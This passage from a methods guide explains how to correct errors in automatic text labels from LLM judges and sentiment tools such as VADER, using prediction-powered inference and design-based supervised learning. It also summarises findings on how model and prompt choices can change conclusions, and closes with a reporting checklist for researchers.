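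The better the tool predicts the human scores, the more it helps. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of human labels saved is roughly R², the share of the variation in human scores that the tool accounts for. The table applies this rule to correlations from several studies, for a project that would otherwise need 400 human labels. The results are approximate because the table uses the squared correlation as R².

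| Tool and what people judged | Correlation | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stance towards Biden or Trump | 0.78 | 155 |
| VADER, regard in sentences about occupations | 0.54 | 285 |
| VADER, tone in BOLD texts | 0.52 | 295 |
| VADER, stance towards Biden in tweets naming both men | -0.10 | 395 |

Using GPT-4o would save more than half the labelling. Using VADER would save about a quarter of it when people label tone, and almost none when they label stance in tweets with two targets.

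Design-based supervised learning is a related method for regressions, such as one that compares stance between two groups while controlling for text length. Egami and colleagues introduced it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). The researcher sets each text's chance of getting a human label and records it. Texts without a human label keep the tool's label, and the others get

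tool label + (human label − tool label) / chance of selection

Suppose each text has a 1 in 10 chance of being checked by a person, and the tool labels a checked text negative (1) but the person disagrees (0). The corrected label is 1 − 10 = −9. It is so far below 0 because it also makes up for about nine similar mistakes in texts nobody checked. The researcher runs the regression on the corrected labels. In tests on 18 social science tasks, the method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should.

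### What the corrections assume

Each method depends on how the researcher chose the texts for human labelling.

| Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Formula for shares | The tool's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in the labelled texts and the texts under study |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic form | The labelled texts are a random sample of the texts under study |
| Design-based supervised learning | The researcher knows every text's chance of selection, and no chance is zero |

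The choice of correction method can determine the result. In the Moltbook study by Ben chaabane and colleagues, the hand-labelled sample was apparently balanced, but the classifier labelled only 8% of posts in the archive negative. If its sensitivity is again 0.84 and its false positive rate 0.08, it labels a third of the balanced sample negative, which is the correct share. Prediction-powered inference would therefore make no correction and leave the estimate for the archive at 8%, while the formula for shares gives (0.08 − 0.08) / (0.84 − 0.08), which is zero.

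If the two error rates are the same in the archive as in the labelled texts, zero is the right answer. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because it then works even when the labelled texts contain a different mix of labels. But the false positive rate is probably lower in the archive, and if so, the formula removes too much. A new random sample would avoid the problem. A researcher who wants extra negative texts in the sample can use design-based supervised learning, as long as she records each text's chance of selection.

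All three methods treat the human labels as correct. If readers mistake blunt dialect for hostility, the corrected results will reproduce that mistake. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* warns that its method can be sensitive to inaccurate human labels. The methods can correct a total, but they don't show which unchecked texts the tool got wrong.

### How labelling choices change a finding

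A researcher using an LLM judge has to choose a model, a prompt and a way of turning replies into labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often these choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance detection, with several prompts each. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

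The risk measure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference in the human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small models did so about half the time. Random conclusions would be wrong about 62% of the time. The most common error was missing a real difference.

These figures somewhat overstate the danger. The researchers counted a conclusion as wrong if human labels led to a different answer about whether a result was statistically significant. Two nearly identical results with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 therefore count as a disagreement. Error rates were close to 70% for results near the significance threshold. But the researchers also dropped texts on which people disagreed, which probably made the models look better.

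A dishonest researcher could easily get a false result by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Some of the models were very small, so a reader might question the choice, but only if the study names the model and lists the alternatives that were tried.

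Human labels were the best protection against false findings. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method reduced the rate to the expected level, but increased the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

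Uncorrected model labels make a study look more precise than it is, because the calculation treats thousands of fallible labels as correct. A proper correction widens the intervals, and small differences stop being significant. The intervals are wider than those from uncorrected labels, which is consistent with the finding that a tuned correction is essentially never worse than human labels alone. Baumann and colleagues recommend relying on human labels alone when a false discovery would be the worst outcome.

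### What to report

A study that uses automatic labels as evidence of opinion can follow a short procedure:

1. Before scoring anything, write down the claim, the target and a definition of each label, with examples of borderline cases. Register the choice of tool, version, prompt and cut-offs.
2. Draw a random sample of the study's own texts from each group. With about 200 texts per group that are not negative, a false positive rate near 5% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.
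3. Have at least two people label each text without seeing the tool's label, and mask the group's name where the text still makes sense. Report how well they agree.
4. Publish a table of human labels against tool labels for each group, so that readers can calculate the error rates themselves.
5. Give the results before and after correction, name the method, and include the uncertainty in the error rates in the intervals.
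6. Repeat the analysis with a second tool and a few reworded prompts, and report every combination tried, including those that gave no difference.

Correction fixes labelling errors, but not the choice of the wrong concept to measure. Even if people label the tone of every paragraph perfectly, the corrected gap between miners and teachers is still a gap in tone, not in opinion.
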